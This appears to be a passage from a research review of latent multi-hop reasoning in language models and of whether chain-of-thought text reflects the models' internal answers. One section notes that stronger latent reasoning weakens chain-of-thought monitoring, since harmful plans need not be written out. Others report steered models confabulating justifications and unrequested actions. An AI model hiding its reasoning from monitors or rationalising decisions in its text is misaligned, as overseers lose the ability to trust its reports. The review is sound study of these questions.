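where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions. It is higher when the predictions are more alike. Because the score ignores whether the answer is right, a model that is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother can still show that it uses what it has stored about him. Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises entity recall fastest, and checked whether consistency rose too. The table shows how often each test succeeded, in percent, at each model's best layer:

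| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 | 50 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 | 50 |

The first hop succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%. Both succeeded in about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. But two independent events with probabilities of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the averages don't show that the model used Stevie Wonder on the same prompts where it recalled him.

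Some types of prompt gave much better results, including those that ask for the national anthem of the country led by a named president. The paper's summary reports strong evidence in more than 80% of cases for up to 23% of types. However, the threshold for both hops together was 64% (80% of 80%), and 12 of the 52 types passed it in the largest model.

The tests also count only the direction of a change, so they treat a tiny rise in consistency the same as a large one. In the 7B model, the first-hop result was best in the last of 32 layers. The model cannot use a hidden state from the last layer when it processes later tokens, so recalling Stevie Wonder there cannot help it find his mother. The result in that layer may partly reflect that writers often put a singer's name right after such a description.

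Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a fundamental limitation of current architectures or training. The result was consistent with a 2023 finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that larger models recalled more single facts but were no better at combining the ones they recalled.

### Detecting and removing shortcuts

A *shortcut* is any way of reaching the answer without using the bridge entity. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But it could also answer correctly without recalling the year, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, and the United States would be a reasonable guess for any question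 about Olympic hosts.

To detect the first problem, researchers can search large text collections for documents that mention both the person and the answer, and drop the question if they find any. To detect guessing, they can leave out part of the question, such as the person's name, and see whether the model still gives the right answer.

In November 2024, a follow-up to the LLaMA-2 study tested models on questions chosen to exclude such shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet composed the facts in 8.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6%, but the best results were above 80% when the bridge entity was a country. So the models could combine facts, but only for some kinds of bridge entity. Countries may be easy because training texts refer to them in many ways and state many facts about them.

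The filtering can miss a document the model was trained on, because developers of closed models don't publish their training data and the search covers only public text. It also probably leaves questions that are harder than average, because well-known people and places are the most likely to appear together and so be filtered out.

### Swapping the bridge entity

A more direct test is to replace the bridge entity inside the model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used *circuit tracing*, which expresses the model's internal activity as readable features and calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California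 ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much stronger evidence than a small rise in consistency. The prompt did not mention California, yet the answer changed to the one that follows from California and the rest of the question. This supports the third of the four claims, that the network uses the intermediate conclusion, at least for very well-known facts. The tracing also found a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises the result by saying that the model has real two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits, so the same answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

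### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such sets of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" with its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. For another 243, the training data included only the single facts.

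On those 243, the models recalled the single facts and usually combined them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The first version of the paper called this failure "the two-hop curse", but further experiments led to a more cautious conclusion.

In one of them, each training document contained both facts about a couple. Llama 3 8B then answered some two-hop questions without writing down the intermediate step. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because training on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can create a direct association between them. The model also succeeded without any training on the facts when the prompt contained both of them among ten unrelated sets.

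The most informative experiment joined an invented fact to a real one. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 collections of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

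The experiment is good evidence that the model can combine facts in new cases, though not reliably, because it had never seen these fictional people connected with the answers. Balesni and colleagues go slightly too far when they regard the result as definitive on the grounds that no shortcut could produce it. One of the people is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and comes from Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname. A model might therefore guess some facts about her country from her name, although a name gives no clue to someone's favourite programming language.

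### When the bridge entity arrives too late

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Suppose layer 20 identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, but the fact about his mother is stored in layer 10. By the time the model has the bridge entity, it has passed the layer where it could look up his mother.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation with *back-patching*, a form of activation patching that copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. The model then runs the later layers again, starting from what it has already computed. This corrected some wrong answers. In LLaMA models, it worked more often at the last token of the prompt, where the second hop takes place, than at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. The successes show that a model can have the information it needs but too few layers left to use it. But the researchers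 tried many combinations of layers, so some of the corrections may be due to luck.

Balesni and colleagues argue that order cannot be the whole explanation. If models stored facts evenly across their layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model still couldn't combine them. This training also made it worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the result but probably does not explain a complete failure.

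In another attempt, they trained layer 10 to represent the bridge entity. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment could not show whether the second hop would have worked if the first had succeeded.

### When the second fact was never a second step

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models store the bridge entity in two incompatible forms. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the first form as if it were the second. Writing the name down solves the problem because the output token then becomes an input.

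Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer transformer with the same hidden-state size as the one in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained it on all the single facts but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. They then tested new combinations:

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
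|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Success depended only on the second fact. The researchers used the model's own output step to read the bridge entity from the hidden state at layer 5, then replaced that state with one for the same entity from a different single fact. They also changed the second relation so that the answer would not already be present. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after the replacement. Later it answered correctly, and its accuracy on the first two groups rose over the same period. So it had learned a representation of each entity that did not depend on how the question described it.

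The remaining problem was in the upper layers. When the model answered a single-fact question, it had found the answer by layer 5. The layers above only had to turn it into an output, and a linear map could imitate them almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, layer 5 held only the bridge entity, and the upper layers had to look up a second fact. They had learned to do this only for facts that had served as second steps in training.

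This connects the two explanations. The lower layers can look up the second fact, but the bridge entity appears in layers above them, and training never required the upper layers to use that fact. This may also explain why a real second fact helped Llama 3 8B. Ordinary text probably uses a fact about Scala in many indirect ways, whereas the invented facts appeared in only a few kinds of question.

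Based on the proposed cause, the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. The model improved greatly on the two groups that had failed, without training on any new two-hop answers. This improvement is better evidence for the proposed cause than the linear map, which only describes a difference between the two kinds of question.

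Other training studies show that this skill is hard to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to answer questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data needed grew exponentially. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models trained on general text scored near chance on a simple two-hop question about birth years. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

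### What current models can do

The largest models now do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Here the bridge entity is 86 and the answer is radon. Texts rarely connect the subject of such a question to its answer, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Some models also received *filler tokens* (here, the numbers from 1 to 300) before answering.

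| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

Users cannot switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The scores are easier to trust because Gemini, like every other model tested, was close to chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

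The effect of filler tokens suggests that a shortage of layers is not the only obstacle. Filler gives the model more places to work in parallel, but it does not lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can take, because each layer can read only what lower layers have produced at other tokens. Retrieving facts from memory also seems harder than chaining them. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of those with four hops.

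These results contradict the idea that models improve at the first hop but not at the second. GPT-4's 9.7% is close to what the best models scored on the shortcut-free test of 2024, although the two tests used different questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored about six times as high as GPT-4 on Greenblatt's questions. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing down the step, and he proposed testing them by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. That question is easier than a two-hop one because a model can look up both numbers at the same time.

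However, a gap remains between answering directly and answering after written reasoning. Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions right when it could reason first, but did worse than Opus 4 when it could not.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Later in 2026, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, at least 20 times each. Four of them are versions of one question. The shortest concerns the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, and asks which element's atomic number matches the length of that inventor's surname. Each longer version replaces one name with a description:

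| Where the question starts | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube's farthest-downstream capital | 70 | 0 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

The design is useful because each version adds one lookup and leaves the rest unchanged. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three, but the estimate is rough because it is based on few questions. Most inventors' surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess would be right about one time in seven, and Astra's 20% on the longest version is hardly better than that. All four versions have the same answer, so a tendency to guess that element would raise every score. But guessing cannot explain why Astra's accuracy fell steadily as the question grew longer, or why Astra scored perfectly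 on other prompts that Sol almost always got wrong.

The improvement matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought. Balesni and colleagues had considered whether a model that cannot combine two facts without writing down the step would also have to write down any complicated harmful plan. That argument is now much weaker. However, trivia questions are a poor guide to planning, because a model planning something harmful may have the relevant facts in its prompt or may have seen them together in training.

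### Running the same layers twice

Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a *looped transformer*, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Once the first pass has found the bridge entity, the second can use the same stored facts to look up the next step. That would remove both proposed causes of failure, the late arrival of the bridge entity and the untrained upper layers. But Sebastian Raschka treats Astra's architecture as rumour. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence.

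Experiments show that looping can have this effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the top four layers of their transformer share weights with the bottom four, and it then succeeded on all four groups of questions. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), one set of looped networks could solve longer chains with each additional loop, up to 25 hops after ten loops.

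But looping does not always work. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested standard and looped transformers on questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. Both kinds of model answered almost none of them. This may be a harder test than the one in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where an entity could have served as a bridge in other questions.

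Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the form the network uses for an input token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. This supports the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters. When one of these networks was trained to predict every token in the text, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell. It failed at the second hop, even though it could still recall both facts.

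## Reading the answer while a model is still writing its reasoning

Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. If a probe can predict the final answer near the start of that text, had the model already decided, and is the rest for show? "Decided" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

- **The answer is predictable from the question.** In the A-B-C example, hidden states that only record the premises let a probe work out C, even if the model has derived nothing yet.
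- **The answer is represented.** A hidden state holds the model's own answer in a form that can affect what it does next. To show this, researchers have to rule out that the probe reads something else, and then change the state and see whether the answer changes.
- **The answer is settled.** Nothing the model goes on to write will change it. Researchers can test this by cutting off or altering the rest of the reasoning.

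A model can represent an answer that it may still change, like a hunch that someone goes on to check. The final answer can also be determined before the model represents it. For example, a model that never makes arithmetic mistakes is certain to reach the right total, but it may not represent that total until the last line of its reasoning.

### Three ways to find the answer early

*Reasoning Theater*, from March 2026, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice among four options, whether or not that choice was correct. They compared three methods:

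- An attention probe reads the hidden states up to that point.
- *Forced answering* cuts off the reasoning and makes the same model choose at once.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the answer it points to, or says that it can't tell.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering did well from the first steps, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. The paper measures how fast each method's accuracy rises along the chain of thought and takes the average difference between the slopes:

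| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the methods improve at the same rate, not that they are equally accurate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero. The contrast is still striking for R1 but clearly weaker for GPT-OSS.

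Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance. An attention probe can do part of the inference itself, a problem that forced answering avoids by using only the model. But forced answering makes the model answer on the spot, so it shows that the model can produce an answer at that point without showing that it had already reached one.

Across R1 and four smaller models of the same family, the probe generally predicted MMLU answers better at the start of the reasoning when the model was larger. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the idea that large models recall many of these answers, while small ones have to work them out.

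The paper calls text *performative* if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final choice had been above 90% since before the first word. A probe can also reach high confidence before the model has settled on an answer. On a question about Python 3, its confidence reached about 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. R1 probably represented that answer at the time, but at step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

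Phrases such as "wait" might reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. The monitor labelled 2.0% of the steps in these responses as reconsidering, backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's summary, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. The researchers also didn't find that shifts in the probe's confidence consistently came before or after changes of mind in the text.

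The probe can also save computation by stopping the model once the probe is confident enough. The paper reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. With thresholds that kept 97% of R1's original accuracy, the savings were 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA. Much of the later text therefore had little effect on overall accuracy, although it may have corrected a few answers and spoiled others.

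### When the answer stops changing

Forced answering can also locate the point after which an answer no longer changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence the *commitment boundary*. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics, this jump was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. The boundary usually came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, so its position depended more on the type of model than on the task.

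Before the boundary, models often became confident of an answer that they later dropped. In GPT-OSS 20B, these temporary answers had an average probability of 69%. This is good evidence that an answer can be available well before it is final, and that some changes of answer are real.

To test whether the text after the boundary affects the answer, the researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95%. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the second condition left the model a correct version of the crucial steps. When they altered half of the later numbers,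 28% of the answers changed, so the model does use that text to some extent.

Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model solved without any reasoning, so their results describe cases where writing out the reasoning helped. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks on which direct answers are hardly better than guesses, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. Xu and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe to read the answer from single hidden states of Qwen3-32B and of a smaller model trained for the tasks. In the smaller model, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, then rose above 90% at the last digit. On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the probe could partly predict the answer from the start, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a rough impression rather than a plan.

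In a simpler check, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of their own reasoning and measured the probability of their final answer. The average probability rose towards the end of the reasoning in nearly all the models, and the paper concludes that they use what they write. That is likely true for at least some questions, but the average can rise even if the answers to many others were settled from the start.

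### Steering an answer before the reasoning begins

If a model represents its answer before writing the first word of reasoning, changing that representation should change the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (March 2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* on five small models not trained as reasoning models. For each of four yes-or-no tasks, they fitted a difference-of-means probe to the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

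They also tested how much each answer depended on the text. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another with a similar argument for the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models:

| Task | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed without reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
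| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, but misleading reasoning still changed more than half of them, so they were not settled in advance. On the logic puzzles, by contrast, the probe's AUROC for Qwen 2.5 3B was only 0.69, but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 correct answers tested. The model could evidently work out these answers without the reasoning, even though a linear probe could not predict them well beforehand.

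Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same length, especially in the larger models. To see how the models justified their new, wrong answers, the researchers had another language model check whether the stated facts were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They describe two patterns:

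- **Confabulation:** the model invents a fact that supports the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- **Non-entailment:** the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that it was the newest.

Cox and colleagues regard confabulation as a sign that the model still reasons competently, but towards a fixed answer. However, in a random sample of 200 steered responses, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. Another 108 had both false facts and a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering had damaged the reasoning itself in more than half of the sample.

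The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. It may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", which would explain the cases where the reasoning was right and the answer wrong. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering before the final answer. Their results show that the direction affects answers, but do not show that the answer was already fixed before the model wrote its reasoning.

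The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues predicted GPT-OSS 20B's answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering had almost no effect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with models deciding whether to call a software tool. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, linear probes predicted this choice before the first word of reasoning with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering at the highest strength changed 11% to 79% of the choices, while a direction from an unrelated task changed none.

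In one example, the user asked for a song, but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100, and then did so.

This supports the view that the direction affects the choice and that the text can be a rationalisation of that choice. The prediction is less surprising, because the prompt lists the available tools. If the list is empty or contains nothing suitable, a probe can predict "no tool" without detecting any decision by the model. The steering continued throughout the response, as in the study by Cox and colleagues.

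### The probe may be reading the next word

A model often mentions several possible answers in its reasoning before choosing one. Just before it writes one of them, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore detect only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon raised this objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026).

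The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the next name is also the final answer, because both then predict the same result. Han and colleagues therefore used artificial puzzles with several candidates and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong one. They kept only cases where the model had not yet named the right candidate and later answered correctly. They then trained two small probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate named (M) and the other to predict the final answer (F).

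With K candidates, a guess at F is right with probability 1/K. M is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learned only this would be right with probability 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract the average of each baseline, b, and define the *emission gap* as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{emit}} = [\mathrm{Acc}(M) - b_M] - [\mathrm{Acc}(F) - b_F]$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy was .966 for the next candidate and .221 for the final answer, with baselines of .234 and .186:

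$$(.966 - .234) - (.221 - .186) = .732 - .035 = .697$$

The paper reports a gap of .696, though rounding the figures and taking median accuracies over three training runs can shift the result slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was .575. So at these positions, the probes could predict what the models were about to write but hardly anything about what they would conclude.

The probe could read the final answer only shortly before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. A probe reading a settled decision should not have lost accuracy once the model had stated the answer.

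A probe can miss a signal, so Han and colleagues tested theirs by adding an artificial one. They took the model's representation of the right candidate and added it to the hidden states at a tenth of full strength. The probe's accuracy for the final answer rose from .221 to .317. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that kind and size, but it could still miss a weaker one or one stored in a different form.

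The researchers also copied the hidden state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. The model then wrote the name that had originally followed the copied state in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without copying. This suggests that the name the model writes next can be largely separate from its final answer, although they treat the test as exploratory.

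The puzzles are a favourable case for the objection. A probe on the prompt could not predict the answer at all, so the model had probably not worked it out before it started writing, and there may have been little early knowledge for a probe to find. The experiment shows that a good probe score can come from the next word, but not that this explains the results on MMLU.

### A case where the final answer dominates

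Han and colleagues found a counterexample themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, let it reason at length, and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They again chose positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. Compared with always guessing the most common letter, the probe gained .230 when predicting the next option and .628 when predicting the final answer. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the gain for the final answer was .402.

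On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions by itself should have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's. This is good evidence that the probe read something about the model's answer, though some of the positions it was tested on came after the text had mentioned that answer.

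The counterexample makes it less likely that *Reasoning Theater* measured only the next word. The objection does not apply to forced answering, which uses no probe. But Han and colleagues could not determine why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments. They tried to test two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the puzzles.

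They also could not establish whether the signals they read cause the final answer. Steering should certainly have worked at the point where the model writes its answer, but when they tried it there, none of 400 answers changed. They therefore could not use the method to test earlier positions.

### Solutions that the written reasoning misses

If a model's hidden states sometimes contain the solution when its written reasoning goes wrong, the text cannot be all of the reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for such cases in school mathematics problems. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B on each problem twice, once asking for written steps and once asking for only the answer. It solved 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without. They then copied single hidden states from the written reasoning into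 the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 problems for which the model's written answer was wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contained the information needed to solve them.

But one success per problem was enough, and the researchers tried nearly every token in about half of the layers. For a typical chain of 180 tokens, that is around 3,000 attempts, so some would probably succeed by luck. When they replaced successful states with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of the attempts still worked.

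States from early in the reasoning worked more often than late ones, and states from verbs and names worked more often than those from the results of calculations. We would expect the opposite if the states stored the solution. The copied state may instead have made the model ignore the instruction and start writing out steps, which it often did. Copying states from the reasoning for a different problem would help to test this.

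A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), combined the states that had worked and those that had failed into one direction for each question. Turning the direct prompt's last hidden state towards this direction raised LLaMA's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. The answers took about 19 tokens instead of 197.

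However, the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the states that worked are those that made the model say "yes", so the direction may contain little more than that word. Averaging the direction over all the questions in a task brought no improvement, and neither did training a program to predict each question's direction from its prompt. The study therefore shows that a small change can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model had found the answer itself. A useful control would be to sort the states by whether they produce a chosen wrong answer and test whether the resulting direction works equally well.

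### Is the reasoning in the text or in the hidden states?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper from April 2026, gives three possible explanations for why extra steps help a model. The written steps may cause the improvement, changes in the hidden states may cause it while the text only partly reflects those changes, or any additional computation may help, whatever its form. The gains from filler tokens support the third explanation.

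The paper argues that hidden states should be the default object of study. Probes can find a model's conclusions in its hidden states before the text states them, written explanations often leave out what influenced an answer, and interventions on hidden states can improve reasoning without any written steps.

The weakest step in the argument is going from evidence that researchers can read or influence this state to the conclusion that it does most of the reasoning. The paper concedes that many of the interventions did not give the compared methods equal amounts of computation, and that a probe alone shows only that the state is predictive. Han and colleagues' results further weaken the argument from timing, because an early signal may reflect the next word. Showing that a hidden state affects the answer isn't enough either, because a transformer computes every written token from hidden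 states and then uses that token to compute new ones. An effect of hidden states is therefore expected even if the text is essential.

The paper proposes separating the explanations by changing the hidden states, the amount of computation and the meaning of the text one at a time, each with a matched control. In its experiments, methods that work on hidden states did best on school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods based on written steps did best on questions that require looking up several documents, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. But the document task counted a written search plan as part of success, which favoured methods based on written steps. The paper limits its claim to "ordinary" tasks, where success does not depend on written steps in this way, and this excludes many of the cases most likely to count against the claim.

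Tests that alter the written reasoning give different results for different models. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one written step, removed everything after it, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the best alternative shrank. On school mathematics, the lead shrank by more than 96% in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, though part of the loss may come from the missing steps. In Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of a set of logic puzzles, the same changes increased the lead by about half.

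High probe accuracy also doesn't show that a model can solve a task. On a bracket task, probes read the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems, so whatever the probes were reading was not enough to produce an answer.
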